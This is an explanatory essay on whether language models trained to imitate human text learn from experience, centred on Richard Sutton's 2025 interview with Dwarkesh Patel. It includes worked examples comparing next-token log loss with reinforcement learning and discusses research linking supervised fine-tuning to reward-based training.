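# Whether imitation of recorded human behaviour counts as learning from experience

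## What is the disagreement about?

In September 2025 the computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not learn from experience. Engineers train these models on an enormous body of writing, adjusting them until they are good at predicting how each passage continues. In the transcript, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton objected that such a model learns from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He added, "Implicitly, the suggestion is you should do what the person did." He would rather have a machine that acts, sees what follows and learns from that, an idea he credited to Alan Turing.

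The remark drew attention partly because Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result and makes high-scoring actions more likely. He won the 2024 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he had argued that general methods which improve with more computing power eventually outperform methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people in the field took the essay as a justification for building ever larger language models, but Sutton was now saying that they had started in the wrong place. He has since acted on this view by founding a company in Toronto, which aims to build systems that keep learning while they operate, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

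### Two questions in one remark

Sutton's two sentences make two claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The first question, whether a language model learns anything from the consequences of its own actions, is factual. People may disagree about what counts as an action or a consequence, but once they settle that, the answer depends on how engineers train the system and how the training changes it.

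The second question, a normative one, is whether a stored example of human behaviour contains any instruction, even implicit, to behave the same way.

A hospital file raises two separate questions. Suppose an entry records that a patient arrived with a fever and a doctor ordered a blood test. The first question is about evidence: can a system trained on ten thousand such entries learn what tests do for patients, even though it has never ordered one itself? The second is whether the entry counts as a recommendation to order a blood test for the next feverish patient. Perhaps it does, weakly, since hospitals try to hire competent doctors. Or perhaps it only records what one doctor did, and whoever decides to build a system that copies the file is treating it as a recommendation. An auditor looking for wasteful tests could read the same entries without intending to copy anyone.

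Answering "no" to the factual question therefore doesn't settle the normative one. Sutton's wording also varied slightly. At the start of the interview he described language models as "doing what people say you should do", and a few minutes later he said the suggestion was to do what people *did*. Following advice differs from copying conduct, because many people don't follow the advice they give. The text that language models train on contains a lot of advice and many descriptions of what people did.

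### The basic terms

A *record* here means a stored pair of a situation and what a person did or wrote in it. Some records also hold what happened next. The hospital entry is a record, and so is any sentence in a book, if the words so far count as the situation and the next word as what the writer did.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Sutton explained it informally to Patel as the part of a system that answers the question "In the situation I'm in, what should I do?" The word "should" is Sutton's addition and isn't part of the mathematical definition. A table of how often drivers in some town run a yellow light is also a policy, even though it isn't advice on how to drive.

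A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome, and a reinforcement learning system is trained to get more of it. The designer chooses which outcomes to reward. Sutton called this choice arbitrary, and said the reward is winning the game for a chess player and probably getting nuts for a squirrel.

A model's *weights* are the stored numbers that determine what it does with its input. Training changes them, but they normally stay fixed while people use the finished model. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a learning algorithm as having two parts: a way of choosing the next action, and one or more rules for permanently changing the weights so that later actions or predictions turn out better.

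*Imitation learning* trains a system to produce the action that a demonstrator took in the same situation. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, the system fits a fixed set of records and never acts during training. These records are *passive data*, meaning that someone else chose the actions. *Own-action data* are records of what the learner itself chose and what followed. A *world model* is internal knowledge that lets a system predict what will happen after an action. Patel thinks language models have very good world models. Sutton doubts that they have any, because he considers predicting what a person would say a different skill from predicting what will happen.

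### One step of each kind of training

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The family of Swiss models discussed below has a text vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example here allows only three tokens after "It was raining, so she took her", with invented probabilities: "umbrella" 60%, "coat" 30% and "time" 10%.

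In *next-token prediction*, the training program looks up what the writer actually put. Say it was "coat". The penalty, or *log loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded word:

loss = −ln(0.30) ≈ 1.20

If the writer had put "umbrella", the loss would have been −ln(0.60), about 0.51, and a model that was certain of the right word would have a loss of zero. The program then changes the model so that the loss on this sentence gets smaller. Underneath the probabilities each word has a raw score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The rule for reducing the loss raises the score of the recorded word by one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other word by that word's probability, all multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 1, "coat" goes up by 0.70, "umbrella" goes down by 0.60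 and "time" goes down by 0.10. The model now gives "coat" 59%, and the loss has dropped to about 0.53. (Actual training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, in far smaller steps, and averages over large batches of text.)

Reinforcement learning on the same sentence starts from the same three probabilities, but no writer supplies the answer. The model draws a word at random according to its own probabilities, and a grader, which may be a person or another program, judges the result. Suppose the developers have told the grader to award one point if the sentence explains how the woman kept dry and nothing otherwise. If the model draws "umbrella", it earns the point. In the simplest version of the method, the training program raises the drawn word's score by one minus its probability, lowers the other words' scores by their probabilities, and multiplies all of these changes by the reward.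 Since the reward is one point, the score for "umbrella" goes up by 0.40, "coat" goes down by 0.30 and "time" goes down by 0.10.

| Next word | Before | After one prediction step (the writer put "coat") | After one reinforcement step (the model drew "umbrella", reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 60.0% | 32.2% | 74.1% |
| coat | 30.0% | 59.0% | 18.4% |
| time | 10.0% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

The reinforcement step made "coat" less likely because the model had not produced it, even though the grader would have given it a point too. If the model had produced "time", the reward of zero would have left every probability unchanged, regardless of which word a writer had originally used there.

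### How engineers make a chat model

Companies rarely publish their full recipes. Anthropic (2026), in the model report on its Transparency Hub, broadly describes how it made Claude Sonnet 5.5, by pretraining on large datasets and then using "substantial post-training" to turn the result into an assistant. The stages in between are easier to see in a fully open model such as Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions that release their data and code along with the weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the following order of work.

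1. *Pretraining*, by far the longest stage, is next-token prediction on a vast body of text, in this case 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages.
2. *Continued pretraining* applies the same objective to a newer mixture, here another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger, with images and audio among them.
3. *Long-context extension* trains the model on longer inputs, so that it can take in up to 262,144 tokens at once.
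4. *Supervised fine-tuning* uses the log loss again, now on several million chosen examples of good answers, with an extra round on long inputs.
5. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* has the model write its own answers to problems whose solutions a program can check, and rewards the correct ones.
6. *Preference optimisation* shows the model pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely.
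7. *Charter alignment*, which only the smaller model goes through, uses the model as its own teacher to bring its answers closer to a public statement of principles.

Other developers divide training into different stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a separate "mid-training" stage after pretraining to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. This stage typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens, with extra mathematics and code.

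Sutton's description fits the first four stages of the Apertus recipe well, because the system works through records and the training rewards it for matching them. It fits the fifth badly, since there the model produces the answer and something checks it. Much of the later argument is about how much this difference matters. The early stages use far more data. Supervised fine-tuning of the smaller Apertus model used roughly 159 billion tokens, less than one per cent of what the two pretraining stages used.

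The phrase "what a person did" does not always fit the fourth stage, because AI models often wrote the examples. For mathematics and instruction following, Xu and colleagues had four other models write step-by-step solutions, then trained Apertus on the ones that passed a check. In other examples, the assistant calls a tool, such as a weather service, and gets a reply. The log loss excludes that reply, so at this stage Apertus reads it and learns to write what follows, but is not trained to predict the reply itself. This small case rather closely matches Sutton's objection that language models learn what to say but never how the world will respond.

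Training stops after a model is released. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, what a person explains to a chat model in one conversation usually doesn't carry over to the next. Within a conversation, the model does respond to what it has just read. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and it doesn't change the model's weights. *Continual learning*, by contrast, goes on during use and lastingly changes what the system knows.

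### Who holds what

Sutton holds that intelligence is learning how to reach goals from one's own stream of actions and their results. In his view, a system that predicts human text has no goal and no way to find out that it was wrong.

Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on one continuum, and that reinforcement learning could not solve hard problems without a model of what people write as its starting point. He explains this position at more length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*.

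Byrnes argues more narrowly that a model with frozen weights may imitate a person as he is today, or as he will be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. But he says it cannot imitate the learning that happens during that month in a way that would also work for years spent building a new field.

Sutton and Patel are closer than one would expect from the title of Patel's episode, which has Sutton calling language models "a dead end". Patel concedes that current models lack continual learning, need far too much data and depend on a supply of human text that will run out. Sutton does not object in principle to starting a system off with human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and new learning should work together, but that historically researchers who grew fond of the first have tended to neglect the second.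 Javed, his former student and co-founder, went further. He was content to let developers do as much pretraining as they like, and accepted the later stages of training too, but objected that the learning then ends.

Much of the disagreement is about how to give AI systems the ability to keep learning, which everyone involved agrees language models lack. Sutton would build systems that learn from experience throughout. Patel suspects that engineers can add this ability on top of language models, perhaps by letting a model decide when to train itself further. Byrnes expects real continual learning to come from an algorithm that changes weights, not from a model trained on records of others learning.

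All of this concerns the factual question. The normative question, whether anyone ought to imitate, has had much less attention. When Sutton said that the records carry a suggestion to do what the person did, Patel next asked whether imitation gives a useful starting point, and his later essay does not discuss the remark. Byrnes's post is about what imitation can reproduce and does not address the normative question.

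## What counts as experience, and can a predictor of people be right or wrong?

Whether language models learn from the consequences of their own actions depends partly on what one means by experience. Sutton appealed to Turing for his meaning, quoting the sentence "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience." It comes from a public lecture that Turing gave in February 1947 on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory (Turing, 2004). Near the end, he addressed the complaint that computers only do what they are told. He imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions when there was good reason, until they had changed beyond recognition and the machine was still doing worthwhile calculations. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and then added much more by his own work. The sentence Sutton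 quoted follows Turing's remark that he saw little significance in a machine that won at chess by following fixed rules.

Sutton defined experience as "the things that actually happen in your life" when he quoted Turing's lecture to Patel. Turing did not define the term in the lecture. He offered a mechanism, the machine's ability to alter its own instructions, and admitted that this alone would not get anyone very far. He did not object to human teaching either. He compared a mathematician's long training to putting instructions into a machine, and said that a machine must have contact with people so that it can adapt to their standards. He thought chess might provide this contact through the opponent's moves. The lecture therefore supports Sutton's wish for a machine that keeps changing as it works, but gives much less support to his case against learning from human examples.

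### Definitions of experience

The American philosopher John Dewey had given a fuller account in *Democracy and Education* (1916). In its eleventh chapter, *Experience and Thinking*, he wrote that experience combines trying and undergoing. We do something to a thing, and it does something to us in return. He held that activity alone is not enough, and that the value of an experience depends on the connection between what we did and what we underwent. By this standard, a doctor who orders blood tests all day but never sees a result gains no experience of what the tests do. Later in the chapter, Dewey described trial and error, in which people keep trying things until something works and then adopt it as a rule of thumb.

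Computer scientists often use the word far more loosely. Mitchell's widely used textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) defines learning as improving at some task with experience. *Introduction*, a set of course notes on the book's first chapter, gives the full definition, in which a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. Any data can serve as E. *Machine Learning* (2004), a set of course slides, gives the example of a computer-controlled vehicle that associates steering commands with sequences of images. If the commands come from a human driver, this is imitation learning, and it still counts as learning from experience under Mitchell's definition.

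A language model easily meets Mitchell's definition of learning. The experience E is the text, the task T is predicting the next token, and the performance measure P is the log loss, which falls during training. Mitchell did treat learning by doing separately. His lecture slides list "active experimentation" and lifelong learning as possible future directions for the field, which would make little sense if ordinary experience already included them.

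Sutton's definition is much closer to Dewey's. He described experience to Patel as a stream of sensation, action and reward that continues throughout life, and intelligence as changing the actions to get more reward. Knowledge, for him, consists of predictions about the stream, either of what will happen after some action or of which events will follow which others. The learner can compare these predictions with the stream as it arrives, so it can keep learning for as long as the stream lasts. The second kind of prediction can be learned without acting, though, as when someone sitting at a window learns that thunder follows lightning.

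*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the most compact definition of experience: data "generated by the agent interacting with its environment". Sutton wrote the paper with David Silver, his former student, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They expect future systems to have long streams of such experience, and to take their rewards from the environment instead of from judgements people make in advance. In their example, an expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging the result. If someone bakes the cake and reports whether it was tasty, the report measures what the recipe led to, and Silver and Sutton call it a *grounded* reward.

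Two of their footnotes make the definition less strict than Sutton made it sound in the interview. According to one, a system that learns by trial and error may adapt by any means, including in-context learning, which does not change the weights. In the other, they write that experience and human data are not exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

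### Applying the definitions to training

Four conditions recur in these accounts:

1. The learner acts.
2. The world responds, so that something different would have happened if the learner had acted differently.
3. Something checks the response, either against a goal or against what the learner predicted.
4. The learner changes as a result.

| | Learner acts | World responds | Check on the response | Learner changes |
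|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey, *Experience and Thinking* | needed | needed | the person connects act and consequence | what works becomes a rule of thumb |
| Mitchell | not needed | not needed | a performance measure | needed |
| Silver and Sutton | needed | needed | a reward, preferably grounded | needed, by any means |
| Pretraining | no | no | log loss against the record | yes, until training ends |
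| Supervised fine-tuning | no | no | log loss against chosen answers | yes, until training ends |

Pretraining fails the first two conditions because the model's output has no effect on what it reads next. In the earlier example about the woman in the rain, the model gave "umbrella" 60%, but the writer had put "coat". The model then predicts the word after "coat", just as it would have if it had given "umbrella" 1% or 99%. In the hospital file, the doctor ordered the test and saw the result. A model trained on the file learns from a record of the doctor's experience without having had the experience itself.

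This depends on how text reaches the learner, and the same text could reach a different learner in another way. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he would want a system that learns from experience to encounter human culture as part of that experience. Such a system might search a library, open a medical textbook to look up a dose, and find that the page doesn't give one. It would then have acted and observed the result, which a learner doesn't do when a developer puts the same page into its pretraining set.

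Supervised fine-tuning uses examples selected for their good answers, so the data now reflects a standard of quality. Apertus's developers, for instance, kept only worked solutions that passed a check, but other models had produced those solutions. Apertus makes no attempts of its own at this stage, so it gets no feedback on whether they would have failed.

Patel would dispute the "no" in the first column, since he regards imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes. The rest of the table is fairly uncontroversial. Both stages count as learning from experience under Mitchell's definition, but neither does under Dewey's or Sutton's.

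### Can there be a right answer without a goal?

Beyond claiming that language models fail to meet his definition, Sutton argued to Patel that a pretrained model is the wrong place to start. He said it has no goal, so nothing makes one output better than another. Without a right output, he argued, there is no truth for the model's knowledge to approximate, so it cannot serve as prior knowledge. He also said that the model doesn't really predict how the world will respond, so no outcome can be unexpected and lead it to adjust.

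Patel replied that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton rejected this because predicting tokens doesn't influence them, and he thinks of a goal as something that changes the world. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

That is a reasonable way to use the word, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. A weather forecaster cannot change the weather and can still be right or wrong about it. The same is true of someone who forecasts what people will do. Suppose the doctors in the hospital file ordered a blood test for 70% of feverish patients, and a model gives the test a probability *q*. Averaged over many such patients, its log loss is

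average loss = −0.7 ln(*q*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The average loss is 0.69 if *q* is 50% and 0.76 if *q* is 90%. It reaches its minimum, 0.61, only when *q* is 70%, the rate at which the doctors ordered the test. Statisticians call a penalty a *proper scoring rule* when forecasters can minimise their average penalty by stating the true frequencies. Engineers can run the same check on files left out of training, so the model can't pass merely by memorising.

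However, the log loss defines a right answer about the record without defining which act is good. Nothing in the formula refers to the patients' health, so if half of the tests were useless, the best value of *q* would still be 70%. If the file also recorded who recovered, the model would have to predict recoveries too, and could be right or wrong about them. But correctly predicting a death would lower its loss just as much as correctly predicting a recovery.

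Part of Sutton's complaint concerns what happens after training, and this part is stronger. He said that a language model learns from something that will never be available during its normal life. During training, the model's prediction can always be checked against the recorded next word. When the finished model answers a new patient's question, there is no recorded correct reply to compare with its answer, and it gets no feedback showing what it should have said.

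When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that developers had in some way given them the goal of finding a proof. But he considers mathematics a matter of computation, closer to planning, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn what its actions lead to.

### Can records be prior knowledge?

In statistics, a *prior* is what one believes about something before seeing the evidence. Sutton objected that a prior has to be about something real, and that pretraining doesn't define what "actual knowledge" would be. But he was happy to let people supply prior knowledge in reinforcement learning, because there the right thing to do is whatever gets reward, and the system can check what people told it.

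This concession supports most of Patel's argument. If prior knowledge is legitimate wherever a reward exists to check it, developers can pretrain a model first and add the reward later. Patel argued that a model of what people write gets some answers right from the start, so there is something to reward.

Pretraining without any reward can make later reinforcement learning possible. Suppose a grader gives a point only for one particular answer, ten tokens long. A learner that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary the size of Apertus's, 131,072, will produce the answer about once in 10⁵¹ attempts, which in practice means never. A pretrained model that gives each correct token a probability of one half will produce it about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to start.

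Silver and Sutton themselves give an example of this kind in AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. Silver and Sutton present this as a triumph of experience, which seems fair given the proportions, but the program did start from human records.

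Sutton's remaining argument, which he made to Patel, is that researchers who start with human knowledge have historically become locked into it and been overtaken by methods that scale better. Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* by comparing two Go programs, AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, and AlphaZero, which used none. Both were better than any human player, and AlphaZero was the stronger. Patel concludes that human data didn't do AlphaGo much harm, even if it wasn't very useful at sufficient scale.

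Go may be a misleading example for either side. When two beginners play random moves, one of them still wins, so a program that plays against itself receives rewards from its first game, whereas a program that types random characters to try to write a working application receives none. AlphaZero's success therefore provides little evidence about whether a program can do without human records in tasks like writing software.

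A prior can also do harm. If a model gives the best action almost no probability, it will rarely produce that action, so the grader will rarely reward it. Silver and Sutton worry about this on a larger scale. They write that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago through God. People needed experiments to get beyond each of these ways of thinking. Patel, restating Sutton's case, similarly says that a model trained on what people had written by 1900 would not come up with relativity from scratch.

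A model can correctly predict what people wrote and still be wrong about the world. Patel accepts the objection that predicting human text is "not ground truth", but argues that the important question is whether it helps a model learn from ground truth later. He may be conceding too much, because some records are measurements. If a harbour master's log lists the time of every high tide, a model can predict the next entry well only by predicting the tides accurately, whatever the harbour master believed about their cause. How much a model can learn about the world from predicting records depends on how closely the records follow the world, and a tide log follows it far more closely than a book of spells.

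### Can a language model be surprised?

Sutton also said that a language model does not predict what a person will say back to it. Patel pointed out that one can ask the model what a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but denied that the answer was a prediction in any substantive sense. He said the model does not change when something unexpected happens.

He was asking that the model both give an event a low probability and change because of it. Pretraining involves both. The log loss of a single event is also called its *surprisal*, and the training program makes a bigger correction when the model gave the recorded word a lower probability. When the writer put "coat", the program raised that word's score by 0.70. If the writer had put "umbrella", which the model had rated more probable, the program would have raised that word's score by only 0.40.

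Patel made a shorter version of this argument, and Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not the world's response to it. That is a fair description of a chat model writing an answer but a poor one of pretraining, where the model has to predict the whole text. This includes the questions in an interview transcript as well as the answers, the verdict that follows the arguments in a court report, and the error message that follows the command that caused it in a programmer's log. Sutton's distinction applies better to supervised fine-tuning, where developers may leave the other side's words out of the loss, as the developers of Apertus did with replies from tools.

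A language model in use still calculates probabilities for the next token at every point in the text it reads, including the user's messages. An engineer could use these probabilities to measure how unexpected a user's reply was, but no training rule adjusts the weights in response.

Patel thought that something like an adjustment still happens within a conversation, and mentioned models that give up on one approach to a mathematical problem and try another. A better example would be a model that runs a command, reads the error message and tries a different command, because in Patel's example the model is reading its own words and the world has not responded to anything. The command example seems to meet all four conditions, if a temporary change counts. Sutton told Patel that these models make no changes based on what happens, yet the footnote in Silver and Sutton explicitly includes adapting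 "in-context based on feedback from the environment". By 2026 Sutton was applying a stricter test, replying "Their weights never change" when an interviewer from Sequoia Capital suggested that chat assistants do some in-context learning.

### Is the disagreement only about words?

Patel suggested more than once that the dispute was semantic. When Sutton told him that nobody in normal life receives training data on what to do, Patel called this a semantic distinction and asked what school was. Sutton withdrew the claim that it never happens, then said that formal schooling is an exception and nobody should base a theory on it. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel wrote that the choice between calling what a pretrained model has learned a world model or a model of humans was also semantic. He uses language models to teach himself biology and history. He argued that people who insist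 the models have no world model are defining the term by the process they think is necessary to build one, and ignoring what the models can obviously do.

Some of the dispute is only about words. A model behaves the same whether or not we call accurate prediction a "goal". The same is true of the word "surprise", as long as everyone is clear about whether the weights change.

Sutton and Patel disagree about more than the word "experience". If they stopped using it, they could both accept every cell of the table above, apart from Patel's reservation about the first column. They would still disagree about how far a system can get when it has not acted during training and does not change afterwards. At least three checkable claims depend on the answer.

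Sutton's claim that such a system cannot learn what will happen after an action could be false even if every cell in the table is correct. Researchers could train a model on hospital files, use it to predict how patients would do under a rule for ordering tests that none of the doctors followed, and then run a trial of the rule. If the predictions matched the results, the model would have learned something about the effects of actions without treating anyone.

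A system trained on records may also fail when it has to act, because during training it always continues from what the recorded person said or did, never from its own mistakes. A car that learned to steer from a careful driver's records may steer badly once it has drifted towards the verge, since the careful driver never went there. The 90-mile drive in *Machine Learning* suggests that such failure isn't inevitable, at least on a highway. It would help to know how quickly small errors grow, and whether some change to the training prevents this.

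The remaining claim is that these systems do not get better with use. Sutton bases it on what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much larger than any mind that nobody can build in everything a system will need beforehand. He told Patel that a new employee has to find out what these particular clients like, "as opposed to what average people like". One could test the claim by giving a system the same job for a hundred days, without any retraining by its developer, and comparing its last week with its first. Patel concedes that the claim is true of current models. He wouldn't be surprised if further training on top of a pretrained model could fix this, but says he is agnostic about how well such techniques will work.

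A system could have one of these failures without the others, although Sutton's use of the single word "experience" makes them seem inseparable. For example, a model might learn from other people's records what a drug usually does and advise on it competently, yet learn nothing lasting from the patient it is advising.

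## Is predicting the next word a kind of trial and error?

Patel suggested to Sutton that a language model early in training is much like a small child trying to say a new word, who usually gets it wrong at first. The model guesses a token, the text contains a different one, and the model improves. He called this "very short-horizon RL", meaning reinforcement learning in which each attempt ends almost immediately. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* makes the claim more definite by specifying that the episode is one token long and that the model "receives reward in proportion to how well it predicted the true token".

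If this is right, imitation and trial and error differ only in degree, and much of Sutton's case against pretraining fails. Both methods change probabilities according to a rule, so we can write out the two rules and compare them.

### One traveller

Suppose a file records how 100 people crossed a river. Seventy took a bridge, which takes 40 minutes, and thirty took a ferry, which takes 25. A learner has to give each route a probability. If s is the situation and a* is the recorded action, then π(a*|s) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to that action. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that makes a quantity grow fastest.

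The log loss is minus ln π(a*|s), so training to reduce it moves the weights along

∇ ln π(a*|s)

For the reinforcement learning version, let the learner draw a route at random from its own probabilities and earn one point if the draw matches the record. Its average reward is the chance of a match, which is π(a*|s). The gradient of a logarithm equals the gradient of the original quantity divided by that quantity, so the average reinforcement step is

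∇ π(a*|s) = π(a*|s) ∇ ln π(a*|s)

The two rules differ only by the factor π(a*|s) in front, which is between zero and one. So for a single record, both change the weights in the same direction, and Patel's comparison holds.

The two methods can change a learner by very different amounts. Suppose a learner gives the bridge 90% and the ferry 10%, and the recorded person took the ferry. A log loss step raises the ferry's score by 0.90 and lowers the bridge's by the same amount. If the learner is instead rewarded for matches, it draws the bridge nine times in ten, gets no reward and does not change. One time in ten it draws the ferry and makes the same change of 0.90, so its average change per attempt is 0.09. If it had given the ferry only 1%, the log loss step would have been a hundred times as large as the average reinforcement step.

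With a single record, the factor changes only how fast the learner gets to the right answer, since small steps in the right direction still get there. But the travellers in the file disagree, so the factor also determines where the learner ends up.

### A hundred travellers

Let p be the learner's probability for the bridge. Averaged over the whole file, log loss changes the bridge's score by

0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.7 − p

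This is zero when p is 70%, so the learner copies the proportions in the file, as it would with the doctors' blood tests. Under a reward for matching, each term also contains the probability of the recorded route:

0.7 × p(1 − p) − 0.3 × (1 − p)p = 0.4p(1 − p)

This is positive for every p between zero and one, so p keeps rising until the learner always takes the bridge. Once p passes 70%, log loss would lower it, but the reward for matching keeps raising it.

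A learner that copies the proportions matches a randomly chosen traveller with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. One that always takes the bridge matches with probability 0.70. A learner rewarded for matches should therefore never pick the ferry, even though thirty people did.

Neither rule uses the journey times. If the reward is instead for speed, say minus one point per minute, the change in the bridge's score depends on the average journey time, which is 25 + 15p minutes. The score then changes by −15p(1 − p), which is always negative, so the learner ends up on the ferry.

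| What training rewards | Final probability of the bridge | Chance of matching a traveller | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the record | 70% | 0.58 | 35.5 minutes |
| Matching the record | 100% | 0.70 | 40 minutes |
| Speed | 0% | 0.30 | 25 minutes |

Reinforcement learning produces both the fastest and the slowest journeys in the table, so what the reward is for matters more here than whether there is one.

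### What the learner finds out

The two methods coincide exactly if the reward is the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the true token. This reward is the log loss with its sign changed, and it leads to 70/30. The learner's action is then its whole set of probabilities, rather than the choice of one route. A reward proportional to the probability itself has the same average as a reward for matching, so it still leads to the bridge every time.

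The resulting process is hard to call trial and error, though. Someone learning by trial and error has to try each option to find out its reward. The training program doesn't try out forecasts, and in ordinary pretraining the model doesn't sample any tokens. The record already determines the reward for every possible forecast, so the program can use calculus to work out which change will help.

A learner also gets much more information this way. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* itself points out that a model rewarded only for outcomes learns very few bits per episode, even if the episode runs to tens of thousands of tokens. A reward for matching the recorded token supplies at most one bit, because it shows only whether the guess was right. Naming the right token out of Apertus's vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) can supply up to 17 bits. A learner told that its guess is wrong can infer the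 right answer when there are only two routes, but with 131,072 tokens it has ruled out just one.

The guess doesn't affect what the model reads next either, an arrangement that engineers call *teacher forcing*.

An episode of trial and error can be as short as a single choice. Reinforcement learning often deals with such choices, called *bandit* problems, such as which of two levers to pull on a slot machine. But pulling a lever reveals what it pays, while guessing "ferry" as the next word in the file reveals nothing about ferries. The child's attempt at a word is more like pulling a lever, because the child makes a sound, hears it, and gets a reaction that depends on the sound.

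### The reward hidden in the log loss

The factor π(a*|s) also matters in practice. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) finds that reinforcement learning reproduces supervised fine-tuning exactly when the reward is 1/π(a*|s) for a match and zero otherwise. In the river example, a learner that gives the ferry a 10% probability draws it one time in ten and then earns 10 points instead of one, which cancels the factor. At 1%, the reward would be 100 points. *GFT* (2026) derives supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning in the same way.

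This is a strange reward because it depends on how low a probability the model gave the answer, which an outside grader would have no reason to take into account. Wu and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning description serves "solely as a theoretical lens", but they think it explains why fine-tuned models often do poorly on new problems. In their account, the model changes most in response to the recorded tokens to which it gave the lowest probability, and so overfits them.

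Their remedy, *dynamic fine-tuning*, multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token. This cancels the 1/π and leaves exactly the gradient of the reward for matching. Their experiments therefore in effect compare the two rules on real language models, using the same records for both.

Wu and colleagues trained five open models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, then tested them on five sets of new problems. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after dynamic fine-tuning. On OlympiadBench, one of the five sets, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 27.1%. The other four models also gained more on average from dynamic fine-tuning.

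On questions of fact, dynamic fine-tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On Natural Questions, a collection of real queries with answers in Wikipedia, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their method reinforcing answers to which a model already assigns a high probability. If a model assigns the right answer a probability of 1%, its update is only a hundredth of the size it would be under log loss, so it hardly learns the fact. In mathematics, the models may already have learned much of what they needed. The researchers found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after dynamic fine-tuning were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, where another choice would often have worked just as well.

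Others have since looked for a compromise. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that dynamic fine-tuning is unstable on some tasks, and *InfoSFT* (2026) proposes concentrating on tokens to which the model gives middling probabilities. The experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice, whatever the best weighting turns out to be. Changing only the weighting raised one average by more than 13 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and lowered the score on factual questions by more than six points.

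*Beyond Imitation* (2025) finds another reward in the same training. It proves that, under certain mathematical assumptions, fine-tuning on tokens is equivalent to a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. The learner's scores then measure how much each action is worth. In the river example, the bridge would be worth about 0.85 more than the ferry, because ln(0.7/0.3) is about 0.85. The travellers may have valued the bridge more because it has no timetable, but nobody could learn from the inferred reward that the ferry is 15 minutes faster.

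### Choosing which records to keep

An engineer can use the journey times without changing the training rule, by deleting the records of everyone who took longer than 30 minutes. Only the thirty ferry passengers remain, so a learner trained on their records with ordinary log loss takes the ferry every time. Its journeys average 25 minutes, as they would if it had been trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for speed, although it never crossed the river during training.

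Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this works. Suppose the reward is one for arriving within 30 minutes and zero otherwise, and call the learner's probability of taking the ferry f. Its average reward is then f. The travellers took the ferry with probability 0.3, so one can also write the average reward as 0.3 × (f/0.3). Any positive number x is at least 1 + ln x, and therefore

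f ≥ 0.3 × (1 + ln(f/0.3))

Training can change only the ln f term on the right-hand side, and minimising log loss on the remaining records increases it. Fine-tuning on filtered records thus raises a minimum that the reward cannot fall below. When f is 30%, as in the original file, the minimum equals the reward. When f is 50%, the minimum is 0.45, and when f is 100%, it is only 0.66. The gap between the minimum and the actual reward grows as the learner's behaviour moves further from that of the people who made the records. Qin and Springenberg acknowledge that reinforcement learning researchers had known this inequality for years, but consider it underexplored for large models.

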